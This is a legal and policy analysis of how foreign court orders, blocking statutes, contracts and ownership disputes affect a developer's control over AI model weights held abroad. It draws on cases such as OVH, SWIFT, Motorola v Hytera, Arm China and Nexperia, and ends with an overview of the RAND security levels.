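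Two years later, the Eleventh Circuit's *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings the Bank of Nova Scotia* (1984) upheld a $1,825,000 fine against the same bank, at $25,000 a day, over records in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. A Cayman court had ordered the bank not to produce them. Nearly all of the fine built up after the legal obstacles had gone, so little of it penalized the bank for obeying foreign law. The fine began on 14 November 1983, three days after the Bahamian attorney general had allowed disclosure and three days before the Cayman governor did. The bank took until 25 January to produce the last of its Bahamian records.

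*Obtaining Records from a Foreign Bank* explains that prosecutors still use "Bank of Nova Scotia subpoenas", which they can serve on any US branch of a foreign bank to get records from its head office. Courts have not always enforced them. Abbell (1987), in *U.S. Court of Appeals for District of Columbia Differs with 11th Circuit*, reports that the D.C. appeals court took a "sharply different view" from the 11th Circuit's that year and refused to punish a bank for declining to break foreign law on foreign soil. But in 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held three Chinese banks in contempt for withholding records kept in China, and the same appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day.

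These cases turn on comity, the respect that courts give to the laws and interests of other states. The Supreme Court set out how to weigh it in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987). People injured in a plane crash in Iowa had sued two aircraft makers owned by the French state and asked for documents kept in France. A French law made it a crime to hand them over except through treaty channels. The Court held that the plaintiffs did not have to use the treaty, and that the French law did not take away an American court's power to order disclosure. Judges should consider:

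- how important the requested material is to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the material originated in the United States
- whether it is available by other means
- how far refusal would harm US interests, and how far compliance would harm those of the state where the material is.

Lower courts often also consider the hardship to the company and whether it acted in good faith. Four of the nine justices would have made treaty procedures the normal first step because they worried that judges would favour their own country when weighing its interests against another's. The Bank of Nova Scotia rulings suggest that this concern was justified.

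### Microsoft's Irish emails and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a federal magistrate in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. The emails were on a server in Dublin, but Microsoft's staff could retrieve them from the United States. The government argued that this access made the warrant valid, while Microsoft argued that the warrant amounted to a search in Ireland. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016 because Congress had not made the Stored Communications Act apply abroad. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The government then got a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

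The CLOUD Act requires email, cloud and similar providers to disclose customers' communications and records in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store them. Model weights on a developer's own servers are not a customer's communications or records, so a US demand for them would usually depend on an ordinary subpoena or warrant and the control test. The main exception is when a developer rents storage from an American cloud company.

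The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a court to cancel a demand if the customer is foreign and disclosure could break the law of a country that has an executive agreement with the United States. A developer ordered to produce its own weights, rather than a customer's data, would have to rely on general comity arguments.

Executive agreements also let foreign governments send orders directly to American providers in serious criminal cases. Without an agreement, US law generally forbids these providers to give foreign governments the contents of customers' communications. Agreements have been in force with the UK since October 2022 and with Australia since January 2024. Neither country may use its agreement to target US persons, which include companies incorporated in the United States, so the UK could not use its agreement to get an American developer's weights from an American cloud company.

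### Canada's order against OVH

On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice ordered the French cloud company OVH and its Canadian subsidiary to produce customer data for the RCMP, Canada's federal police. The police wanted subscriber information and metadata linked to four internet addresses on servers in France, the UK and Australia. According to court documents obtained by heise online (*Canadian Court*), the Canadian subsidiary had no technical access to its parent's data. Under French law, those responsible for disclosure faced up to six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000. France's economy ministry confirmed that direct disclosure would be illegal, and its justice ministry offered to speed up a request under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty. OVH had already preserved the data.

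Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies on 25 September 2025. She found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, where the group operated data centres and sold its services as a single global business. She also found that the subsidiary had enough of a connection to the data, partly because it had helped police obtain foreign data before. She saw little real risk of a French prosecution and held that the police did not have to use the treaty.

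A lawyer argues on privacylawyer.ca that the main precedent, a British Columbia case about the advertising site Craigslist, was a poor guide because Craigslist had already agreed to comply with a Canadian order. He also argues that a subsidiary's past help is evidence of cooperation, not control, and that Canadian subsidiaries would now be wiser to refuse. This second argument is persuasive. An AI developer's subsidiary that once fetched a file from headquarters as a favour to the police could find it harder to claim later that it has no control over the weights held there.

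Canadian law seems unsettled. Months after the ruling, Canadian law professor Geist (2026) wrote that a production order has no extraterritorial force and that Google, for example, has no legal duty to comply with one. OVH applied for judicial review, but the outcome is unclear. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and obstructing justice, and said the companies would contest the charges.

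In Canada, OpenAI has also asked a court to review an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the order, issued in September, requires the company to produce information about its policies and its applications' interactions with the person who carried out a mass shooting. It is unclear whether OpenAI disputes the commissioner's jurisdiction or only the scope of the request, which does not appear to include weights.

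### Laws that forbid compliance

The French law in the OVH case is a blocking statute, a law that forbids compliance with certain foreign demands. Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a similar purpose: it makes a foreign order to disclose personal data enforceable in the EU only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, although a company can sometimes rely on another legal ground for the transfer. Article 48 protects weights only if they contain personal data. EU data protection authorities accepted in December 2024 that some models may contain personal data, because people might be able to extract training data from them.

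Article 32 of the EU's Data Act fits most model weights better, since it covers non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. The version that took effect on 12 September 2025 required providers to take measures against foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. The ban covers weights as well as personal data. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan and revoke its business licence.

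A blocking statute rarely stops a foreign court from issuing an order. It gives the company an argument that is only as strong as the risk of punishment at home. The Ontario judge could easily discount the French law because prosecutions under it were rare. *Clarifying The Law On Digital And AI Sovereignty* (Bernier, 2026) therefore describes legal measures to block or, "more realistically", manage foreign access to data.

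States can also block foreign export controls, as several did in 1982. The United States had forbidden foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign firms using American technology, to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to order several companies, including subsidiaries of American firms, to ignore the ban. A Dutch court saw no good basis in international law for applying the ban to Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with a Texan parent, so it ordered the company to deliver its goods. The United States imposed sanctions on some of the European companies but lifted the ban that November.

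The pipeline dispute is one of the closest precedents for a conflict over weights. Local companies had to obey the host state, and the home state eventually changed its policy. But that dispute was over a commercial project the Europeans wanted to complete, and the United States might be much less willing to back down over a model it considered dangerous.

### SWIFT and the copy in Virginia

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between thousands of banks. In 2001 it kept a full copy of its messages at each of two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia. A payment from Paris to Madrid therefore left a record in the United States.

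After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began serving subpoenas on SWIFT's American centre to trace terrorist funding. SWIFT complied but negotiated limits on how the Treasury could search the messages. American newspapers revealed the secret programme in June 2006, and that September Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian data protection law. The programme continued because the second copy of the messages was still in Virginia, where SWIFT would have faced penalties for refusing.

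SWIFT then built a new centre in Switzerland and, from the beginning of 2010, kept messages between European banks only in Europe. The Treasury could no longer get them from the Virginia centre. The United States negotiated with the EU, although it could have argued that SWIFT, which still had US operations, controlled the European copies and had to fetch them.

The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010, and a revised one took effect on 1 August. Under the revised agreement, the Treasury sends each request to SWIFT with a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks whether the request meets the agreed conditions, including whether it is as narrow as possible. A request that Europol approves is legally binding in both the EU and the United States. The Treasury may search the messages only for terrorism investigations, and independent overseers can block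 a search.

The Treasury's power to compel disclosure had depended on where the data was physically stored. Moving the data gave European authorities a veto that years of legal objections had not, though it did not recover the messages the Treasury already had. A developer can similarly reduce a state's leverage by keeping no readable copy of its weights there, although this helps less if local staff can still download one. The developer also has to act earlier than SWIFT did, because a single disclosure gives away an entire model. SWIFT's move still protected most of what mattered because new payment messages arrive every day.

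### An order to surrender weights

Suppose an American developer keeps a readable copy of a model at its London subsidiary. Criminals have used the model in a cyberattack, and a British judge orders the subsidiary to give the police the weights. The US Commerce Department has sent the developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, requiring a licence for any transfer of the model, and the department refuses to grant one.

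The Aérospatiale factors do not bind English courts, but an English court would consider similar questions. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2019), the Court of Appeal confirmed that an English judge who has considered the actual risk of prosecution can order disclosure that breaches foreign criminal law.

The police request is specific, since it covers one identified file. The file's importance is more doubtful, because the police mainly need to know what the model did, and logs and supervised tests could probably show that. The weights' origin in the United States favours the developer. The police also have other options, such as testing the model on the developer's machines or making a treaty request, though a British judge might find the treaty as inadequate as the American judges did in the Bank of Nova Scotia case. Britain has a serious interest in solving a crime, and the United States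 has a serious interest in stopping a dangerous model from spreading. The developer faces a real risk of prosecution, since the letter names it.

On these facts, the judge should replace the order with one for supervised testing, which the United States would also find much easier to license. The result could easily differ if the British government wanted the weights for national security, because judges usually defer to ministers.

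If neither state gives way, the penalties depend on what the company does:

| What happens | Who faces a British penalty | Who faces a US penalty | Who has the London copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subsidiary hands over the weights | Nobody | The subsidiary, and the parent if it took part, for an unlicensed transfer | The subsidiary and the police |
| The subsidiary refuses | The subsidiary and possibly its managers, for contempt | Nobody | The subsidiary, unless the police seize the server |
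| The parent deletes the copy after the order | The subsidiary and anyone who helped, for contempt or obstruction; possibly the parent | Nobody | Nobody |
| The police seize the server without help | Nobody | Probably nobody, because the company transferred nothing | The police |

The penalty may fall on someone other than the person who made the decision. If headquarters tells its London subsidiary to refuse the host state's order, the local manager risks jail. If the manager complies, the parent may lose export privileges in the United States. Local staff therefore have a strong personal reason to obey the host state, whatever their employer wants.

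A court can balance these interests only while it still controls the outcome. In *Rogers*, the Swiss records stayed at the bank during eight years of litigation, so the American judges could still decide what should happen to them. The London subsidiary, however, could copy the weights for the police in minutes. An English appeal court might later overturn the order and tell the police to return the file and delete their copies. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), which concerned tapes that the tax authorities had already received, the US Supreme Court accepted that this kind of remedy has some value. But no judge could be sure that the police had found every copy, and foreign states are generally immune from orders to return or delete files in American courts.

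The most important ruling may therefore be the first, on whether to suspend the order until an appeal is heard. OVH's lawyers asked for a suspension, arguing that the companies would otherwise suffer "irreparable harm" before a higher court could hear the case. A developer would need to make the same request before anyone copied the file. That would be impossible if secrecy rules stopped the subsidiary from telling its parent and the subsidiary did not object itself.

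## Can contracts and ownership make a foreign unit obey?

A developer can write a contract that obliges whoever holds its weights abroad to contest a government order and ask a court to suspend it. It can also instruct a subsidiary directly, because it appoints the directors. Both methods depend on people in the host state complying, and on a local court to compel them if they refuse. They work reasonably well while the foreign firm wants to keep its relationship with the developer, but much less well once the local managers or the host government want something else.

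### The clauses that matter

A purpose clause limits what the holder may do with the weights. It might allow a cloud company to run the model for named customers but not to retrain it or use its answers to train another model. For a signing key, the clause should list the exact releases the contractor may sign, because users' machines will accept any signature made with the key, authorised or not.

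A ban on onward transfer bars the holder from passing the weights to a subcontractor or an affiliate without consent. It should count remote administrator access as a transfer, since someone who can log in can copy the weights without anyone sending them. It should also cover a sale of the contractor, which would otherwise give the new owner control of the weights without a transfer.

Audit clauses let the developer inspect logs, enter the premises and question staff. The developer should keep these rights after the contract ends, until it is satisfied that the contractor has deleted everything.

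To handle government demands, developers can adapt the European Commission's 2021 standard contractual clauses, which companies use to send personal data out of the EU. The recipient must tell the sender promptly if a public authority demands the data. If local law forbids telling the sender, the recipient must use its best efforts to get the ban waived. It must also review the demand's legality, challenge it if it has reasonable grounds, seek to suspend it while the court decides, and disclose as little as possible. A contractor under a British technical capability notice could do most of this, but could not tell the developer about the notice without permission. Some contracts therefore call for a regular statement that no demand has arrived, so that its absence serves as a warning. A host state might treat the missing statement as an illegal disclosure.

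Return and deletion clauses take effect when the contract ends, the contractor breaches it, or a change in the law makes the arrangement illegal. The contractor usually has to certify in writing that it has deleted every copy, including backups. The developer cannot verify this if the contractor held the weights in readable form.

Step-in rights, which come from outsourcing and infrastructure finance, let the developer take over the service if the contractor defaults. They work only if the developer can get into the building and the computers. The developer should therefore have its own administrator credentials and door passes from the start, because a hostile contractor is unlikely to hand them over later.

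An export-control clause requires the contractor to follow the home state's export rules and impose them on its own subcontractors (lawyers call this flow-down). After the letters to Anthropic, the clause should also require the contractor to stop running a named model within hours of a new licence requirement. Obeying such a clause could be risky in China, where the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets a Chinese company sue anyone who carries out "discriminatory restrictive measures" that a foreign state has taken against that company.

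A developer should sign the same terms with its subsidiaries, even though it can already give them orders. If someone else gains control of a subsidiary, the developer will at least have a contract to sue on.

### Enforcing a promise in another country

A California judgment against a contractor in Frankfurt has no force there until a German court recognises it. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention makes recognition easier between its members, which include the EU and, since 1 July 2025, the UK. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so it does little for an American developer with an American judgment. China has not joined. The convention also excludes interim orders and intellectual property disputes, which may include some claims over stolen weights. A separate Hague convention, from 2005, covers judgments from courts that the parties chose exclusively in their contract. Under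 it, a developer could win a contract case in London and enforce the judgment in Singapore.

Most developers would do better with arbitration, in which the parties agree to accept the decision of a private tribunal. Under the New York Convention of 1958, which more than 170 states have joined, including the United States, China, Singapore and the UAE, the winner can take the tribunal's award to a court in any member state where the loser has assets. That court must enforce the award unless one of a few exceptions applies, such as when the loser wasn't properly notified of the case or the tribunal decided something outside its remit.

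A court can also refuse to enforce an award if enforcement would be contrary to its own state's public policy. Courts in the main commercial centres interpret this exception narrowly, and a lower court in mainland China needs approval from the Supreme People's Court before it can refuse a foreign award. But a dispute over a model that the host government wants to keep is more likely than most commercial disputes to fall under this exception. The host state can also change the rules. Since 2020, Russian law has let Russian companies under foreign sanctions take disputes to Russian courts even if they agreed to arbitrate abroad.

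The developer most urgently needs an order that stops the contractor from copying or moving the file. Setting up a tribunal takes months, but many arbitration bodies can appoint an emergency arbitrator, who usually rules within about two weeks. Courts disagree about whether the New York Convention, which was written for awards that settle a dispute, covers interim orders. Singapore and Hong Kong have passed laws to enforce emergency arbitrators' orders. Elsewhere, the developer should go straight to a court where the server is. The English courts can grant an injunction within hours, without first hearing the other side, even in support of an arbitration in another country.

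An injunction from a court outside the host state is much weaker. The bank UniCredit had guaranteed payments under construction contracts with RusChemAlliance, a Russian company, and the guarantees required disputes to be arbitrated in Paris. RusChemAlliance sued in Russia instead. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court upheld an injunction requiring it to drop the Russian case. A Russian court then threatened UniCredit with a €250 million penalty unless it got the injunction lifted. UniCredit had assets in Russia, so it asked the Court of Appeal in London to cancel the injunction, and the court agreed in February 2025.

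Even a friendly court may excuse the contractor. In *Ralli Brothers v. Compañia Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), English merchants hired a Spanish ship to carry jute to Barcelona and agreed to pay part of the freight there. Before the ship arrived, Spain capped the price of carrying jute well below the agreed rate. The English Court of Appeal held that the merchants did not have to pay the amount above the cap, because paying it was illegal in Spain, where it was due. American contract law can also excuse a party when a foreign government's order prevents it from performing.

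Suppose an English-law contract requires a Singapore company to delete a developer's weights on request, but a Singapore court has ordered the company to preserve them. Under *Ralli*, the developer probably could not recover damages for the failure to delete. The rule depends on where the contractor must perform, not where it is based. In 1939 the same court made a Hungarian company pay a debt due in London although Hungarian law forbade the payment. A developer could therefore ask the contractor's parent company to promise to pay a fixed sum in London if the weights are not deleted, even if a government order prevents deletion. Such a promise might survive *Ralli*, but few contractors would accept it, and the payment would not remove the weights from Singapore.

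### Motorola's nine years in court

If a foreign holder steals weights, an American developer can also sue for theft of trade secrets, even without a contract. The best guide to how far such a claim extends is *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. From 2007, Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, recruited three Motorola engineers in Malaysia. One stayed at Motorola for a time while secretly on Hytera's payroll and downloaded documents at Hytera's request. He and a colleague took more than 10,000 technical documents from Motorola's secure databases. The files included source code, which Hytera used to build a line of radios that it sold worldwide.

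Motorola sued in 2017. The jury awarded $764.6 million, which the trial judge cut to $543.7 million. On appeal, Hytera no longer disputed the theft but argued that American law did not cover its foreign sales.

The argument succeeded for copyright. To recover for foreign sales, Motorola had to prove that an act of copying in the United States had led to them. Its main server was in Illinois, but it kept duplicates in other countries so that engineers there could work faster, and it could not show which server the thieves had used. A developer that keeps identical copies of a model in a dozen cloud regions would face the same problem unless its logs showed which copy a thief had read.

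The trade-secret claim was more successful. The court held that section 1837, the Economic Espionage Act's rule on conduct abroad, also applies to civil suits, and that Hytera had met its test by showing the radios at American trade shows. Motorola could therefore claim profits from sales anywhere in the world, and the court upheld $407.4 million on this claim, two-thirds of it punitive damages. *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (2024), by two scholars on the Transnational Litigation Blog, calls this hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's caution about applying American law abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Motorola Ices Win as Justices Let Trade Secret Law's Reach Stand* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Hytera's appeal in February 2025. The ruling therefore stands, but it does not bind courts in California or New York.

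The ruling helps a developer whose rival sells a stolen model internationally, because the rival will probably do some business in the United States. It is much less useful against a foreign agency that runs the model in its own building.

Collecting the money has been slow. The original judgment came to $631.6 million with interest and legal fees. *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera* (Critical Communications Review, 2026) reports that Hytera had paid $232 million of it by 4 July 2026, nine years after Motorola sued and about 18 years after the downloads began. The court was still recalculating the copyright damages. Meanwhile, according to the Seventh Circuit, Hytera deleted stolen documents instead of producing them, invented evidence of research costs and filed a secret lawsuit in Shenzhen. The Critical Communications Review (2025) lists two contempt findings, in August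 2023 and April 2024. Hytera made its first royalty payment only after the first finding.

Motorola also failed for years to get the order it most wanted, a permanent ban on selling the radios. In December 2020 the trial judge refused the ban and instead ordered a royalty, which he later set at all of Hytera's profits on the radios. In 2024 the appeals court told the trial court to reconsider that refusal. Law360's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. et al v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd. et al* shows that Motorola was still asking for the ban in October 2025.

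In a parallel criminal case, one of the seven employees charged pleaded guilty, and the other six were still at large in March 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Damages are a better remedy for stolen radio technology than for stolen weights. They work best when the victim's main loss is money and a court can reach enough of the thief's money to cover it. Motorola could measure Hytera's profits because Hytera sold a product. An intelligence agency that uses stolen weights to find software flaws makes no profit, and the people it attacks are not parties to the developer's lawsuit. Contractors often cap their liability at roughly a year's fees, and a small one would go bankrupt long before it covered the cost of training a frontier model. Two of Hytera's American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

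Theft might also be harder to prove than it was for Motorola, whose minor coding errors appeared in the same places in Hytera's software. Retraining a stolen model changes its weights, although the result may stay close enough to the original for an expert to recognise it. By the time the developer won, the model would be obsolete. These claims are useful mainly as a deterrent, mostly against commercial firms with assets in the United States or in a country that will enforce the award.

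### Arm China and the company seal

Ownership seems to give more control than a contract because shareholders can replace managers who disobey, but replacing them can take a long time. Arm, the British chip designer owned by Japan's SoftBank, sold a majority stake in its Chinese business to local investors in 2018. In June 2020 the board of the joint venture, Arm China, voted to remove its chief executive, Allen Wu, after an investigation found that he had not disclosed conflicts of interest. TechNode (2022) reports that Wu refused to leave and kept the company seal, a stamp that authorises official documents in China.

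Wu was also Arm China's registered legal representative, the person the Shenzhen authorities recognised as able to act for it. PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage* explains that this role and the seal let him go on signing legal documents for the company. The seal worked much like a signing key that its owner has not managed to revoke, because banks and officials checked the stamp, which the board's vote did not change.

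The shareholders regained control on paper in April 2022. Arm sought new registration documents and a new seal because Wu would not give up the old ones, according to *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* in Tom's Hardware. Arm (2022) announced on 29 April that the board had unanimously appointed Liu Renchen and Eric Chen as co-chief executives and that Shenzhen had registered Liu as legal representative. In the South China Morning Post, Pan attributed the outcome partly to apparent help from the Chinese government and noted that Liu sat on Shenzhen's political advisory committee.

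Li (2022) reported in *Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On* that Wu still disputed the vote. Days later, employees posted a letter opposing the change on the company's own website, according to Clarke (2022) in *ARM China staff post open letter pledging loyalty to Allen Wu*, so the new managers evidently did not yet control the site. Arm never got full control of the venture. Before listing its shares in New York in 2023, it told investors that neither it nor SoftBank controlled Arm China's operations.

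Throughout the dispute, Arm could decide which new processor designs to send to China. Wu had the staff, the premises and the designs Arm had already delivered. The majority owners eventually won because a local registry accepted their paperwork, which might well have taken longer if Beijing had preferred Wu.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it, and it owns several Chinese subsidiaries. Since October 2025, Wingtech has lost control of Nexperia, and Nexperia has lost control of its Chinese subsidiaries. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China.

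On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under a Cold War-era law, out of concern that knowledge and production would leave Europe. According to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*, the order barred Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or personnel for a year. On 4 October China's Ministry of Commerce banned exports of certain components that Nexperia made in China. On 7 October the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, upheld the suspension of Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech. It also put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator.

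On 18 October the Chinese unit told its employees to ignore instructions from the Netherlands, as Caixin Global's *Wingtech's Nexperia China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Parent* (2025) reports. In its *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia accused the Chinese entities of taking their own company seals without authority, opening new bank accounts, and telling customers to pay into them. It said they had also refused to pay for wafers, the discs of silicon that the Dongguan plant cuts into chips. The Chinese unit complained that headquarters had interrupted its wafer supply.

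China relaxed its export ban after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in late October, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. But the court's measures stayed in force, and the company was still split in February 2026, when the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run.

On 3 March 2026, Nexperia's headquarters disabled the office accounts of every employee in China. Caixin Global's *Nexperia Disables China Staff Accounts as Control Dispute Escalates* (2026) reports that this blocked Office 365 and SAP, the software the company used to manage orders and production. Nexperia (2026) called it a protective measure, saying that since late 2025 the Chinese managers had moved more than 100 machines to a separate network and removed hard disks from company laptops.

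The two sides disagree about the damage. Nexperia said that the cut-off locked no manufacturing systems and that the Chinese unit fixed any side effects within hours. The Chinese unit described significant disruption but, according to The Standard's *Nexperias China unit says most operations have resumed*, soon reported that most operations were running again. On either account, the parent's strongest technical measure did not stop most operations for long. The Chinese managers had had about five months to prepare for it.

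The Chinese unit then replaced what it had lost. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, in a Chinese state newspaper that relies on Wingtech's filings, reports that by the end of August 2026 the unit had a new SAP system and held all the data in it. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* adds that it had found other wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant. Headquarters no longer knew how the business was doing. In October it said that the Chinese subsidiaries had given no substantive response to its requests for financial data, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* reports that Wingtech's auditor also could not verify 57 per cent of the company's assets, most of them in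 parts of Nexperia that Wingtech could not enter.

Both sides have since gone to court in their own countries. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), alleging that they helped carry out discriminatory Dutch measures. That wording closely follows China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. In August the Dongguan court froze Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries for three years. On 2 November it barred the defendants from selling or transferring shares, intellectual property and other assets, with fines of 100,000 yuan a day, according to Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026).

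Nexperia sued in Amsterdam the next day. The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that, according to Wingtech, Nexperia wants $2 billion, partly on the ground that the Chinese subsidiaries breached internal agreements with the Dutch company. So Nexperia had contracts with its own subsidiaries, and after a year of open disobedience those contracts have given it a claim for damages in a Dutch court.

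On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), which relies on Wingtech's own filing, reports that Wingtech must withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days. Most breaches carry a penalty of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech replied that it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China, and warned that anybody who helped to break the Chinese orders could be liable there (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*).

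As of 16 November, the court-appointed officials running Nexperia were about to ask investors whether they wanted a stake. Wingtech says the officials had proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders take control of the rest. The officials deny trying to divide the company but accept that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries.

### Baltika's beer licences

The Russian state openly took control of a foreign-owned company. Carlsberg, the Danish brewer, announced in March 2022 that it would leave Russia, and in June 2023 it agreed to sell Baltika, its Russian subsidiary. On 16 July, before the sale closed, President Vladimir Putin put Baltika's shares under the temporary management of a state agency, and Baltika got a new director. Carlsberg still owned the shares but could no longer use them to run the company.

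Carlsberg still owned its international brands. In October 2023 it terminated the licences under which Baltika brewed Carlsberg, Tuborg and other beers, and gave it until April 2024 to stop. Baltika sued in St Petersburg, and Russian courts sided with it, at least provisionally. In November the police detained two Baltika executives over an alleged plan to transfer trademarks to Carlsberg. The dispute ended in December 2024, when Carlsberg sold Baltika to a company led by two of its long-standing employees and the parties settled their lawsuits. Carlsberg also got Baltika's shares in breweries in Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan, which the Russian state could not simply keep because the breweries were outside Russia.

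A contractor with readable weights needs a licence to run the model lawfully, but it can physically run the model without one. Only the host state's courts can order the contractor to switch the model off.

| Case | What the parent still controlled | What the local unit controlled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm China, 2020–22 | Board votes; new processor designs | Seal, legal registration, staff, designs already delivered | New legal representative registered in April 2022 |
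| Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries, from October 2025 | Its own wafers, IT accounts, business outside China | Dongguan plant, seals, bank accounts, staff, later its own IT system | Unresolved on 16 November 2026 |
| Baltika, 2023–24 | Brands outside Russia; legal title to the shares | Breweries, recipes, staff, sales in Russia | Sold to a company led by Baltika employees in December 2024 |

In all three cases the local unit kept whatever was already on site, and the parent's remaining influence came from things it had not yet handed over. That influence faded as the unit found substitutes. Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries took about six months to replace their software and roughly a year to rebuild their wafer supply. A foreign unit with readable weights could run the model from the first day if it had the chips.

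These disputes became public because they went badly, and most subsidiaries follow instructions for decades without incident. The disputes also took place in China and Russia, where courts are less independent of the government than those in London or Frankfurt. But the Enterprise Chamber, an independent court in an EU member state, took away nearly all of Wingtech's votes within weeks. A developer should therefore not assume that its shares will always give it control, even in a friendly country.

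### Microsoft's copy in Switzerland

Some customers fear the opposite, that the home state will order an American company to cut them off. On 30 April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would contest any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, in court if necessary, and would write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. He said Microsoft would also store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them to keep services running if it lost in court.

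This arrangement addresses the weakness that Nexperia's Chinese managers spent months overcoming, because the partners would not have to build a replacement under pressure. It would also deliberately weaken the home state's power to stop a service by giving orders to the parent. How much depends on details the announcement left out. If Microsoft has to release the code itself or supply the decryption key, a US order could forbid it to do so. If an independent custodian in Switzerland already has a readable copy and standing instructions to release it, Microsoft could not easily prevent the release, though the custodian and the partners might still need American export licences if the code were controlled.

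Code alone would not keep a cloud running for long. The partners would also need trained staff, spare hardware and a way to sign updates that customers' machines accept. Microsoft promised copies of its code and did not mention model weights. A developer that made the same promise for weights would be agreeing in advance to give up custody just when its home state most objected, and it could not take the copy back if the two governments later settled their dispute.

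## How can weights be run abroad without the holder being able to copy them?

A developer that wants to avoid Arm's or Nexperia's position can set up its foreign machines so that the people there can run a model without ever having a copy they could keep. Several technical measures protect the weights fairly well against hackers and dishonest employees, but none reliably stops a government that has the machines and plenty of time.

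### Who might copy the weights?

An outside intruder who breaks in over the network starts with no permissions and has to find the model, get it in readable form and send out a very large file before anyone stops the transfer.

An employee already has some of that access. A rival company might bribe an engineer, or a government might threaten the engineer's relatives. The engineer may work for the developer, the cloud company or a subcontractor the developer has never heard of.

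The site operator controls the building, the power supply and the network cables. Its technicians can open a server and attach a device to it, and its administrators often control the software that manages the machines.

The host state can order the operator to do any of these things in secret. It can also take the servers to a laboratory and study them for years. If it has a capable intelligence agency, it may try breaking in over the network first, because that is cheaper and less obvious.

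### The five security levels

RAND (2024) created the usual scale for the security of weights after interviewing 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Each of its five levels is defined by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. The higher levels require several independent layers of security, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

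| Level | Strongest attacker the system can probably stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 8 |

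This scale is poorly suited to assessing the threat from a hostile host state. It ranks attackers by skill and resources, and many of its measures, such as guards and searches, depend on the defender controlling who enters the building. An intelligence agency that couldn't steal a model from Virginia might easily steal one in its own capital. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a foreign site at SL3 or SL4 could resist its host government.

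There appears to be no public audit of the security levels (SLs) that developers have reached. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on SL5, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. In 2026 the newsletter attacksurfaceai put them at roughly SL3 in *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Both are informal judgements, but they are consistent with Anthropic's statement in May 2025 that its own controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

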